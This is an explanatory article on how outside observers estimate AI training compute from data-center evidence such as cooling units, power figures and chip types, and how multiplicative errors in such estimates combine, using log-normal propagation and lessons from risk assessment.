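# How errors compound in outside estimates of AI compute and capability

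## How does an outside observer estimate AI capability from a data center?

Companies train advanced AI models in data centers, large buildings that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Researchers measure the enormous amount of arithmetic that training takes in FLOP and call a model's total its training compute. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers used in AI training, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. More training compute generally goes with a more capable model, so an observer with no access to the company can try to estimate the capability of its models from its data center. The observer uses satellite images or permit records to estimate the number of chips, then converts chips into training compute and training compute into capability. Each conversion multiplies or divides by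 a number that the observer knows only roughly.

Outside observers estimate training compute because developers seldom publish it, usually for competitive reasons. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. He conceded that disclosing this had a downside. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that labs also rarely share internal data such as loss curves, which track how well a raw model compresses text.

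Secrecy matters more when someone has to enforce a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules, such as a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. A verification judgment is a decision, based on an estimate, about whether a party has stayed under such a limit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists reasons to set limits on training compute: a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a compute provider can check it without seeing proprietary details. In September 2026, Anthropic similarly called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

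Baker and colleagues expect less from remote observation. Their main proposals rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices next to the chips, and people with inside knowledge, and they class satellite images as a less robust supplement. But many of the devices they describe do not exist yet, so for now an outsider without informants must rely mostly on what is visible from outside the data center.

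### From the building to the chips

The observer first has to find the site. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, searches news, company announcements, permits and satellite images. It estimates in *Methodology* that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. Most of the sites are American, but coverage is expanding. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, for example, lists a November 2026 report on what Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, implies about China's compute gap.

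What gives a site away is heat. A modern AI data center produces so much of it that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on the roof, where an analyst can count the units and often the fans. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that the type of unit, the number of fans and their diameter yield a cooling capacity. The next conversion is

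IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical power that reaches the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other losses. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and used the model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

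When overhead images show no obvious cooling equipment, an observer can turn to permits and utility figures. Backup diesel generators need air-quality permits, which record how many generators a site has and how large they are. Utilities sometimes publish capacity figures as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes using such figures for Colossus, the xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The analyst saw a third in the satellite image, about as large as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it had about the same capacity. The utility reported a total supply of 300 MW, while Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW.

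A grid connection supplies the whole facility, which uses around 1.3 times as much power as its IT equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). An observer who treats a 300 MW connection as 300 MW of IT power will overstate IT power and every estimate based on it.

From here on, the numerical examples use an invented data center, called the example site. It has 300 MW of IT power, so it draws roughly 390 MW in total.

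Images taken from outside a data center don't show which chips it contains, so Epoch AI infers the type from the owner and the date. It estimates which chips the company was acquiring and assumes that they go into service about three months after sale. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for instance, it assumes Nvidia's B200. The example site also uses the B200, in a rack called the GB200 NVL72 that links 72 of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the chip's power at 1,200 watts.

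Dividing 300 MW by 1.2 kW would give 250,000 chips, which is far too many. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking, and some of the IT power goes to equipment outside the AI servers altogether. For the GB200 rack Epoch AI derives a combined overhead of 1.74, so each chip accounts for about 2.09 kW:

300,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 144,000 chips

### From the chips to a training run

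A chip's peak speed depends on its number format, which sets how many bits it uses for each number. FP8 uses eight bits and BF16 uses sixteen, so FP8 is less precise but typically allows about twice as many operations per second. The format is chosen in software, so an observer can't determine it from the building. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, and the example site does too.

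NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 for the rack of 72 chips, or 10×10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. But the company normally quotes performance "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Sparsity doubles the rating but doesn't apply to most training, so an observer who used the listed figure would overstate the relevant rating by a factor of two. Without sparsity, the rating is 5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP8 and, by the same arithmetic, 2.5×10¹⁵ in BF16. SemiAnalysis lists the same two values.

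With 144,000 chips, the site has a peak of 7.2×10²⁰ FLOP/s. Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert such totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (an older, widely used chip) that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI divides by 1.979×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the H100's 8-bit peak without sparsity. The example site then has about 363,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly two and a half per chip.

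No training run reaches the chips' peak speed, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at around 30–50% for large distributed runs. The estimate for the example site uses 0.4.

The 90-day length of the run is an assumption. Drone and thermal images can help establish when a site began operating, but they do not show when a particular run began or ended. The Federation of American Scientists finds that once construction is over, parked vehicles may be the only visible signs of activity.

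The remaining factor is the capacity share, the fraction of the site's computing capacity that goes to the training run in question. Even after a perfect analysis of a data center, Epoch AI sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it they use, because rental contracts are often secret. Evidence from whole companies suggests that the share can be small. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. According to the reported figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI split its total 2025 compute about evenly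 between research and development and inference, which means running finished models for users.

These are averages over a company and a year, and Denain and Wu measure dollars rather than FLOP. A single large site can devote a much larger share of its compute to one run while that run lasts. The 0.3 used for the example site is a guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, which would reduce the guesswork if outsiders could trust the reports.

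All of this fits on one line. With P for IT power, w for power per chip, h for the overhead, F for peak FLOP/s per chip, u for utilization, T for duration in seconds and s for capacity share, training compute C is

C = P ÷ (w × h) × F × u × T × s

| Input | Value at the example site | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IT power, P | 300 MW | Assumed |
| Power per chip, w | 1.2 kW | Documented for the B200 |
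| Combined overhead, h | 1.74 | Documented, an estimate from the rack's specifications |
| Peak speed per chip, F | 5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Documented for 8-bit numbers without sparsity |
| Utilization, u | 0.4 | Assumed, from the middle of a documented range |
| Duration, T | 90 days (7.78×10⁶ seconds) | Assumed |
| Capacity share, s | 0.3 | Assumed |

The result is about 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP. The run uses about 43,000 chips around the clock for 90 days, or 93 million chip-hours. Only three of the seven inputs are documented, and those three are correct only if the observer has identified the chip correctly. The peak speed also depends on using the right number format.

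### From training compute to capability

Training compute is an input. What a developer gets out of it depends on the design of the model, the choice of data and the training procedure, all of which improve over time and differ between companies. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, relative to some reference method. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

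effective compute = C × algorithmic efficiency

If the example site's developer used methods three times as efficient as the reference, its 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to 2.0×10²⁷ FLOP with the reference methods, but the satellite image would look the same.

McCandlish's remarks, as IT之家 reports them, suggest that this multiplier has mattered a lot recently, with much of the gain in capability coming from better algorithms rather than from more compute alone. Compute tracked the advance of the frontier less accurately than outsiders had expected, so a limit on training compute alone could miss some fairly capable models.

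The last conversion turns effective compute into an estimate of capability, which requires a scale for measuring capability. The best models reach the top scores on most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, within months or a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) statistically combines many benchmarks to place model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single numerical scale, and uses that scale to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves.

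When a developer publishes neither the size of the model and its data nor the hardware and duration of the training run, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark performance. This is sensible for filling a database, but an observer could easily reason in a circle by using the estimate to predict the same model's capability, since the estimate was derived from that model's benchmark scores.

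### Why the errors come as factors

The formula only multiplies and divides, so an error in one quantity changes the result by the same factor. If the example site's true IT power is 1.4 times the estimate, then the true chip count, peak speed and training compute are also 1.4 times their estimates. In absolute terms, the error is 120 MW of IT power, 57,000 chips, 2.9×10²⁰ FLOP/s of peak speed and 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. An observer using absolute errors would have to recompute them at each step, and they wouldn't apply to a site of another size.

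When uncertainty is large, an error is better stated as a factor than as an amount. "Within a factor of two" of 300 MW means between 150 and 600 MW, a reasonable range for a building seen only from above. "Plus or minus 300 MW" has the same upper end, but its lower end would mean the data center draws no power. Factors also cancel when multiplied, so a chip count too high by a factor of 1.25 and a utilization too low by the same factor give exactly the right product. If one is 25% too high and the other 25% too low, the product is about 6% too low. Epoch AI states the possible errors of its cooling and power estimates as factors for IT power.

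Judging whether a site complies with a compute limit works the same way. The example site's estimate is below a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP by a factor of 1.5, so the judgment depends on whether the estimate could be off by more than that. The assumed number format alone can change the estimate by a factor of two.

After Anthropic's disclosure, a commenter called Vladimir_Nesov on the web forum LessWrong revised an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 models, in the discussion under a post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The earlier guess was 3×10²⁶ FLOP in the 8-bit format FP8, using about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. The commenter had expected developers to settle on FP8 because Nvidia's Rubin chips run it 4.4 times as fast as BF16, while older chips run it only twice as fast. The disclosure covers "most" of the year's models without naming them, but the commenter thought several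 of the Opus models probably fell under 10²⁶ FLOP and considered what a fourfold cut would imply. The revised guess was that the model trained in BF16 on about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. Half the hardware at half the speed, other things equal, gives a quarter of the training compute, or 7.5×10²⁵ FLOP. The commenter also lowered the utilization used to estimate the model's running costs and halved the assumed amount of training data per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Anthropic had given only a ceiling on the total, so the commenter had to guess which inputs to change, and a shorter run on the original hardware would have fitted the ceiling just as well.

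## How do errors combine when estimates are multiplied?

If the errors in the inputs to the training-compute formula are independent, multiplying their error factors overstates the likely error in the result. For example, if IT power could be off by a factor of 1.4 and the capacity share by a factor of two, the product could be off by a factor of 2.8, but only if both errors are in the same direction and as large as they are likely to get. Independent errors are in opposite directions about half the time, and then they partly cancel.

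### From a product to a sum

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since ln(a × b) = ln a + ln b, and they turn division into subtraction. The formula for training compute becomes

ln C = ln P − ln w − ln h + ln F + ln u + ln T + ln s

In the sum of logarithms, an error in any input adds or subtracts the logarithm of the error factor. Overestimating IT power by a factor of 1.4 adds ln 1.4, or about 0.34, and underestimating it by the same factor subtracts 0.34.

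The observer doesn't know the actual error, only roughly how large such errors tend to be. The log spread, written σ, measures this. It is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm, which means the square root of the average squared error in the logarithm. The reason for working with squares appears when two errors combine. If the logarithms of two inputs are off by a and b, the squared error of their sum is

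(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Suppose the errors average zero and are independent, so that knowing one would not help anyone guess the other. Then ab is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and its average is zero. Only the averages of a² and b² remain, and the same holds for any number of inputs:

σ_total = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Squaring the relative errors before adding them removes any minus signs, so dividing by an uncertain number adds as much uncertainty as multiplying by it. This rule doesn't hold when errors have a common cause, because the product of two errors, ab, then no longer averages zero.

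The derivation works for error distributions of any shape with a finite spread, but the observer has to choose a shape to turn σ into an interval. The usual choice is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Sums of independent normal quantities are normal, so products of independent log-normal quantities are log-normal, and the median of the product is the product of the medians. The 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP at the example site is therefore a median estimate if the seven inputs are medians.

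According to Slob's *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (1994), multiplicative models are very common in risk assessment and can be solved with a desk calculator. Analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation instead, which draws many random values for each input and recomputes the result each time. When the inputs are independent and log-normal, simulation only approximates what the formula gives exactly.

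### Converting between a factor and σ

In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The 90% interval of a log-normal quantity therefore runs from the median divided by k to the median times k, where

k = exp(1.645σ) and σ = ln(k) ÷ 1.645

This k is the 90% factor. For an 80% interval the constant is 1.282, and for a 95% interval it is 1.960. Engineers who assess spacecraft reliability call the same quantity the "error factor". *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, defines it as the square root of the 95th percentile divided by the 5th, which is convenient when a source gives only the two ends of a range.

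| Factor | σ if it describes an 80% interval | σ if 90% | σ if 95% | Mean ÷ median, 90% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 2.66 |

"Accurate to within a factor of two" is incomplete without a probability. If the factor of two describes an 80% interval, the equivalent factor for a 90% interval is 2.4. If it describes a 95% interval, the equivalent factor is 1.8.

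### Ten steps, each good to a factor of two

In an estimate with ten independent steps, each with a 90% factor of 2, each step has σ = 0.693 ÷ 1.645 = 0.421. The combined σ is 0.421 × √10 = 1.33, which converts back to a 90% factor of exp(1.645 × 1.33), or about 9. Multiplying the ten factors would have given 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The constant 1.645 cancels along the way, so an observer whose intervals all have the same probability can skip σ and combine the factors directly:

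k_total = exp(√((ln k₁)² + … + (ln kₙ)²))

If n independent estimates are each uncertain by a factor of k, their product is uncertain by a factor of k to the power √n. For ten estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of 2, this is 2 to the power 3.16, or about 9. Vasco Grilo's Effective Altruism Forum post *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo* (2024) gives the same rule for the ratio between any two percentiles of each input. In the ten-estimate case, the 95th percentile of each input is 4 times the 5th, and the 95th percentile of the product is about 80 times the 5th.

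When some steps are more uncertain than others, the most uncertain step contributes disproportionately to the combined error. The factors from the start of this section, 1.4 for IT power and 2 for the capacity share, combine to 2.16. IT power adds little because its squared logarithm is 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the capacity share. Eliminating the uncertainty about IT power would only reduce the total from 2.16 to 2.

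### Compounded conservatism

Health-risk assessors had to deal with the problem of multiplying worst-case values long before anyone estimated training compute. To estimate the cancer risk to someone living near a hazardous-waste site under Superfund, the US cleanup program, an assessor multiplies the concentration of the contaminant by the person's intake, the length and frequency of exposure and the potency of the chemical, then divides by body mass and an averaging time. Like the formula for training compute, this calculation multiplies and divides several inputs, and a cautious assessor may be tempted to choose a pessimistic value for each one.

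The Environmental Protection Agency had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993) argue in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that the agency's own guidance prescribed methods and exposure values whose pessimistic assumptions compounded, so the resulting clean-up requirements gave far more protection than the agency's criteria called for.

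Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes the effect in terms of percentiles. If an analyst sets each of several independent inputs to its 95th percentile, the result lies at some higher percentile of its own distribution. The formulas above show how much higher. Let z be the number of standard deviations at which the analyst sets each input, 1.645 for the 95th percentile. The result then lies at

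z′ = z × (σ₁ + … + σₙ) ÷ √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

With four equal steps, the fraction is 4 ÷ √4 = 2, so z′ is 3.29, which corresponds to the 99.95th percentile. The analyst wanted a value that the truth would exceed one time in 20, but the truth would exceed this value only one time in 2,000. Setting all four inputs near their 79th percentiles would have given a true 95th percentile. In the ten-step case, the true value has about a one in ten million chance of being more than 1,024 times the median.

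Bogen notes that the amount of compounding depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. Inputs set at their medians don't compound, because the z-score there is zero. Four equally uncertain inputs, each set at its 75th percentile, put the result at its 91st.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, adds a second measure, F, which is the value an analyst gets by setting every input at a given percentile, divided by the actual value at that percentile of the result. If four steps each have a 90% factor of 2, multiplying the ends gives 16 where the correct factor is 4, so F is 4. For ten such steps, F is 114. Cullen also examined five published simulation studies with more complicated models and found that conservatism compounds dramatically in some cases and much less in others. It stays small, for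 example, when one uncertainty is much larger than the rest. If one step has a 90% factor of 10 and three others have 1.2, multiplying the ends gives 17 where the correct factor is 10.2, so F is 1.7.

Superfund assessors erred only towards protecting people, but an observer of a data center who multiplies the ends of every interval errs in both directions. Around a median of 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP, ten steps, each with a 90% factor of 2, give a 90% interval from 7.5×10²⁵ to 6.0×10²⁷. Multiplying the ends gives 6.5×10²³ to 6.9×10²⁹, a range of six orders of magnitude that would be useless for most purposes. It also has no stated probability, so nobody can tell how cautious it is. *Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models* (Rai and Krewski, 1998) describes a trend in risk analysis away from single conservative estimates and towards full distributions.

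One argument for the cautious method is that people's intervals are usually too narrow. Britton and colleagues warn that experts asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile tend to give something closer to the 25th and 75th. If so, a stated 90% factor of 2 covers only the middle half of the possibilities, and the true 90% factor is 5.4. Ten such steps combine to a factor of about 210 rather than 9.

Multiplying the ends is a poor remedy, however, because the extra width depends on the number of steps, not on how overconfident the experts were. With the same overconfidence, multiplying the stated factors gives 16 for four steps, when the true combined factor is 29, but 1,024 for ten steps, which is five times too large. Widening each input first and then combining them with the square-root rule works better.

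### Median and mean

A quantity that is equally likely to be half or double an estimate averages 1.25 times that estimate. For the same reason the mean of a log-normal quantity is always above its median:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

If the error in a single step is lognormal and the true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 2 of the median, the mean is 9% higher than the median. After ten such steps with independent errors, the mean is 2.4 times the median, and the true value falls below the mean about three times out of four.

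The median is useful for judging whether a site is more likely than not to have exceeded some amount. The mean is the right choice for adding up sites, because the expected total of several uncertain quantities is the sum of their means. If every site in a country had a 90% factor of 9, the expected total would be 2.4 times the sum of the median estimates.

Problems arise when a source gives a single "best estimate" without saying whether it is the mean or the median. Britton and colleagues consider a component with a reported failure rate of 50 per million hours. If 50 is the mean, the median is 40 at a 90% factor of 3 and only 20 at a factor of 9, so greater uncertainty makes the component look more reliable. If 50 is the median, the mean rises to 62.5 at a factor of 3 and 122 at a factor of 9. They advise treating a lone central value as the median.

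Whether an estimate is read as a median or a mean can matter a good deal for a compute limit. Suppose the example site's estimate of 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP had a 90% factor of 9. The chance that the run exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP would be 38% if the estimate is read as a median and 17% if it is read as a mean.

### Powers

Some conversions raise a quantity to a power. If Y is proportional to Xᵇ, then ln Y equals b × ln X plus a constant, so the log spread of Y is that of X multiplied by the absolute value of b, and the 90% factor is raised to that same power. For example, the area of a cooling fan grows with the square of its diameter, so a 90% factor of 1.1 on the diameter becomes 1.21 on the area. Powers below one shrink the error, so taking a square root reduces a factor of 4 to a factor of 2.

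A quantity that appears twice as a factor in a formula is squared, so its spread doubles from σ to 2σ. Two independent inputs that each have a spread of σ give a combined spread of only 1.41σ, because their errors can partly cancel.

Unlike an error in a factor, an error in an exponent grows as the observer extrapolates further, so no single factor describes it. Suppose Y is proportional to a power of X, and an observer who knows Y at a reference value of X extrapolates with an exponent that is too high by 0.1. At ten times the reference value of X, the estimate of Y is too high by a factor of 1.26. At a thousand times the reference value, it is too high by a factor of 2.

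### Why the usual percentage formula fails

Science students learn a similar rule for percentages. If the errors are independent, the relative error of a product is the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors, so errors of 3% and 4% combine to 5%. This works because ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small. For example, ln(1.05) is 0.049. The approximation fails for an error of a factor of two, which is +100% in one direction and −50% in the other, while the logarithm changes by 0.69 either way.

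The approximation replaces the true formula with a straight line near the best estimate. It is acceptable only if the terms it leaves out are negligible, according to the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which publishes international guidance on measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008).

In the ten-step case, the terms that the percentage rule leaves out make up 60% of the variance (the squared standard deviation). Each step has a standard deviation equal to 44% of its mean, so the rule gives 139% for the product, while the exact figure is 221%. If the observer then uses the rule's figure to draw the usual symmetric 90% interval, it runs from −1.3 to 3.3 times the mean. The lower end is impossible, because a site can't perform a negative number of operations. The correct interval runs from 0.05 to 3.7 times the mean. The upper ends are close only because two errors offset each other.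 The rule's standard deviation is too small, which makes the upper end too low, while assuming symmetry makes it too high.

Impossible values of this kind are common in published research. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, collected examples from many fields, including a study that described insulin concentrations in rat blood as 296 ± 172 picomolar. Two standard deviations either side of the mean gives −48 to 640, which would mean that 4% of the rats had less than no insulin. Their remedy is to convert the two numbers to log-normal form:

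median = mean ÷ √(1 + (SD/mean)²) and σ = √(ln(1 + (SD/mean)²))

For the rats this gives a median of 256 and a 95% interval of 87 to 753. An observer can also use the conversion when an input is stated as a mean with a standard deviation (SD). It keeps the mean and SD and changes only the assumed shape of the distribution.

Taking logarithms before propagating the errors avoids the problem because it turns the product into a sum, which is linear and needs no approximation. JCGM requires no special condition for propagating standard deviations through a linear formula.

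### When the log-normal form is justified

Adding squared log spreads requires the inputs to be independent. Converting the total σ to a 90% factor also requires the logarithm of the result to be roughly normal. If every input is log-normal, the result is exactly log-normal. If there are many independent inputs and none dominates, the result tends towards a log-normal distribution even when the inputs have other shapes. This follows from the central limit theorem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many small effects look normal. Limpert and Stahel see this as grounds for making the log-normal distribution the first choice whenever causes multiply, at least as an approximation.

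Neither reason applies well to a single data center. The formula has only seven inputs, and the capacity share is a guess whose error could easily outweigh the others. JCGM warns that its standard method may fail when one non-normal input dominates, and the same is true of a dominant input whose logarithm is not normal. The inputs also can't all be log-normal, since a share can't exceed one and the number format takes only a few values. For such an estimate, the log-normal form is useful mostly because it lets the observer do the sums by hand.

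How much a wrong assumption about the shape of the error distribution matters depends on which percentiles the observer needs. Suppose the error in the logarithm followed a two-sided exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The chance of an error more than 1.645 standard deviations too high would be 4.9% instead of 5%, so the 90% factor would hardly change. But the chance of an error more than 3.29 standard deviations too high would be about ten times as large, at 0.5% instead of 0.05%.

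Past errors suggest that long tails are a concern. In *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models*, Shlyakhter compared stated uncertainties with actual errors in repeated physical measurements, measurements of uranium in soil, national population projections and forecasts for the US energy sector. He described the large errors with an exponential distribution and proposed widening stated ranges by a safety factor based on past errors in the relevant field.

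In *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk*, Smart (2020) compared probability distributions with data on cost overruns and found that both the normal and the log-normal underestimate the probability of extreme overruns. A power law, whose tail shrinks much more slowly, is more useful for those extremes. Organizations usually set budgets at the 70th percentile or below, where extremes matter less, but Smart found the log-normal problematic there too. Outside estimates of training compute don't yet have a comparable record, because developers rarely publish the true figure.

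## How uncertain is each step from the facility to training compute?

Combining errors requires a log spread for every input, but some spreads have better evidence than others. Epoch AI has checked its estimates of IT power against other figures, and researchers have measured how much electricity AI servers draw. But no one has published an error figure for the chip type at a single site, the number format, the length of one training run or the capacity share. The example site's spreads for these four inputs are judgments, and individual cases can only show whether they are reasonable.

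### IT power

Epoch AI's cooling model can't be exact, because how much heat a cooling unit removes depends on the conditions it runs under. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. When it compared the model with other figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures, so the largest disagreement was a factor of 1.3.

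These comparisons make the model look a little better than it is, because Epoch AI used the reference data to tune it. The largest error was higher before the tuning, and a model adjusted to fit one set of sites will usually fit the next site less well. Epoch AI's more cautious figure is that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value 80% of the time. That corresponds to σ = 0.336 ÷ 1.282 = 0.26 and a 90% factor of 1.54, which the example site's calculation uses. With a log-normal error of that size, the estimate would be off by more than a factor of two for about one site in 120.

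One error was probably much larger. When analysts applied their model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers instead. Even if the true capacity was as high as 500 MW, the estimate was three times too high. The log-normal distribution above gives an overestimate of that size a chance of about 1 in 70,000, and Epoch AI covers only 96 sites.

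It is more accurate to allow for such mistakes by keeping the narrow distribution and stating a separate probability of a gross error than by widening σ. Making a threefold overestimate a one-in-fifty event would require a σ of 0.53, which would raise the 90% factor from 1.54 to 2.4 at every site, including the many where the analysts identified the equipment correctly. A separate 2% chance of misidentification hardly changes the 90% interval, but it makes a threefold overestimate over a thousand times more likely. The analysts noticed the Fairwater error because the answer was absurd, but a similar mistake that turned 200 MW into 300 MW would have given a plausible result.

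Estimating a site's power from its backup generators can give too low a figure. Operators often install enough generators for peak demand, but sometimes they install far fewer, and this is becoming more common at the largest sites. A power figure from a utility or a company may refer to the whole facility, whose total power is 20–50% above IT power across the sites Epoch AI covers. An observer who knows that a figure is for the whole facility can divide it by 1.34 to estimate IT power and be off by at most a factor of 1.12 within that range.

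The uncertainty is larger when it is unclear whether a figure refers to IT power or facility power. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns a 90% chance that this meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant facility power. The resulting correction factor has a median of 0.99 and a 90% interval from 0.73 to 1.05, so the true IT power could be well below 1.9 GW but is unlikely to be much above it.

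Estimates also depend on dates, because large sites open in stages. Colossus 2, xAI's second data center near Memphis, is unusually well documented because its owner, SpaceX, is a public company and has disclosed chip counts. Even so, Epoch AI could only estimate a one-in-three chance that any of the site's second block of 110,000 chips was operating at the end of 2025. That block would have raised the combined computing capacity of the two Colossus sites by half.

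### From power to chips

Part of the IT power goes to equipment other than the AI chips. An observer who knows the chip can use data sheets to find how much goes to other equipment within the server. Total server power is about 1.53 times chip power for the GB200 rack and 1.82 times for Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 server, so using one chip's ratio for the other would change the chip count by 19%. For IT equipment outside the AI servers, Epoch AI uses a further factor of 1.14, with a 90% interval from 1.00 to 1.35. That interval corresponds to a 90% factor of about 1.16, or σ = 0.09, an uncertainty small enough to leave out of a rough calculation.

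These calculations all use rated power, the maximum the manufacturer specifies, but servers seldom draw that much. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined measurements of an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data from clusters of up to 64 such servers. The server is rated at 10.2 kW, but even the most computationally demanding training workloads drew no more than 76% of that on average.

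The researchers then compared three ways of estimating the energy a training run uses. Multiplying the run's length by the servers' rated power gave an average error of 37%, mostly because servers draw less than their rated power. Counting only the chips' rated power gave an average error of 27%, usually an underestimate because it omits the rest of the server. Overstating by 37% and understating by 27% are both off by a factor of 1.37. A statistical model fitted to the measurements was off by about 11%, and by 5.4% on workloads left out of the fitting. For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, the fitted model gives 49 GWh and the servers' rated power gives 68 GWh.

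How much this matters depends on whether an outside observer has evidence of a site's electricity use or of its capacity. If utility records show how much electricity the site used, dividing by the servers' rated power would undercount its H100s by about a quarter. Capacity estimated from cooling equipment is closer to the rating, because that equipment has to handle peak demand. An operator that has measured its servers could still install more of them than the ratings suggest, about 16% more if it planned for 8.76 kW, the highest reading from any server in the main dataset. The evidence is thin, since it covers nine workloads, six of which lasted less than an hour, and commercial runs use tens of thousands of chips.

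OpenAI's disclosure shows how accurately power can be converted to computing capacity when the total power is public and most of the chips come from one supplier. Epoch AI converts 1.9 GW into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, a factor of about 1.3. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, is 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The power-based estimate is 384,000, with a 90% interval from 276,000 to 485,000, and the spending-based estimate is just above that interval at 506,000.

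### Chip type and number format

OpenAI's total covers a whole fleet, so wrong guesses about the chips at different sites partly cancel, which can't happen in an estimate for a single site. Suppose an observer is sure that the example site has 300 MW of IT power but doesn't know which chips it contains. Epoch AI's figures for three common chips give the following totals.

| Chip | IT power per chip, with overheads | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents at 300 MW | Training compute, other inputs unchanged |
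|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 206,000 | 3.8×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 226,000 | 4.2×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Nvidia B200 in a GB200 rack | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 363,000 | 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP |

Mistaking H100s for B200s would overstate computing capacity by a factor of 1.76. This error is smaller than the difference in speed between the chips because H100s use less power, so more of them fit in the building.

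Nobody has published how often inferring the chip from a facility's owner and date gives the wrong answer. Epoch AI works out who owns which chips mainly from analysts' estimates, company statements and financial accounts, which cover some owners better than others. Microsoft and Meta rely mostly on Nvidia, but Google and Amazon both buy Nvidia chips and make their own, so knowing that one of them owns a site isn't enough to identify its chips. Relying on the date can also cause errors. Rack heating problems reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, after the cloud companies had received the servers. An observer who assumed the usual three-month lag might have counted chips at a site before they were switched on.

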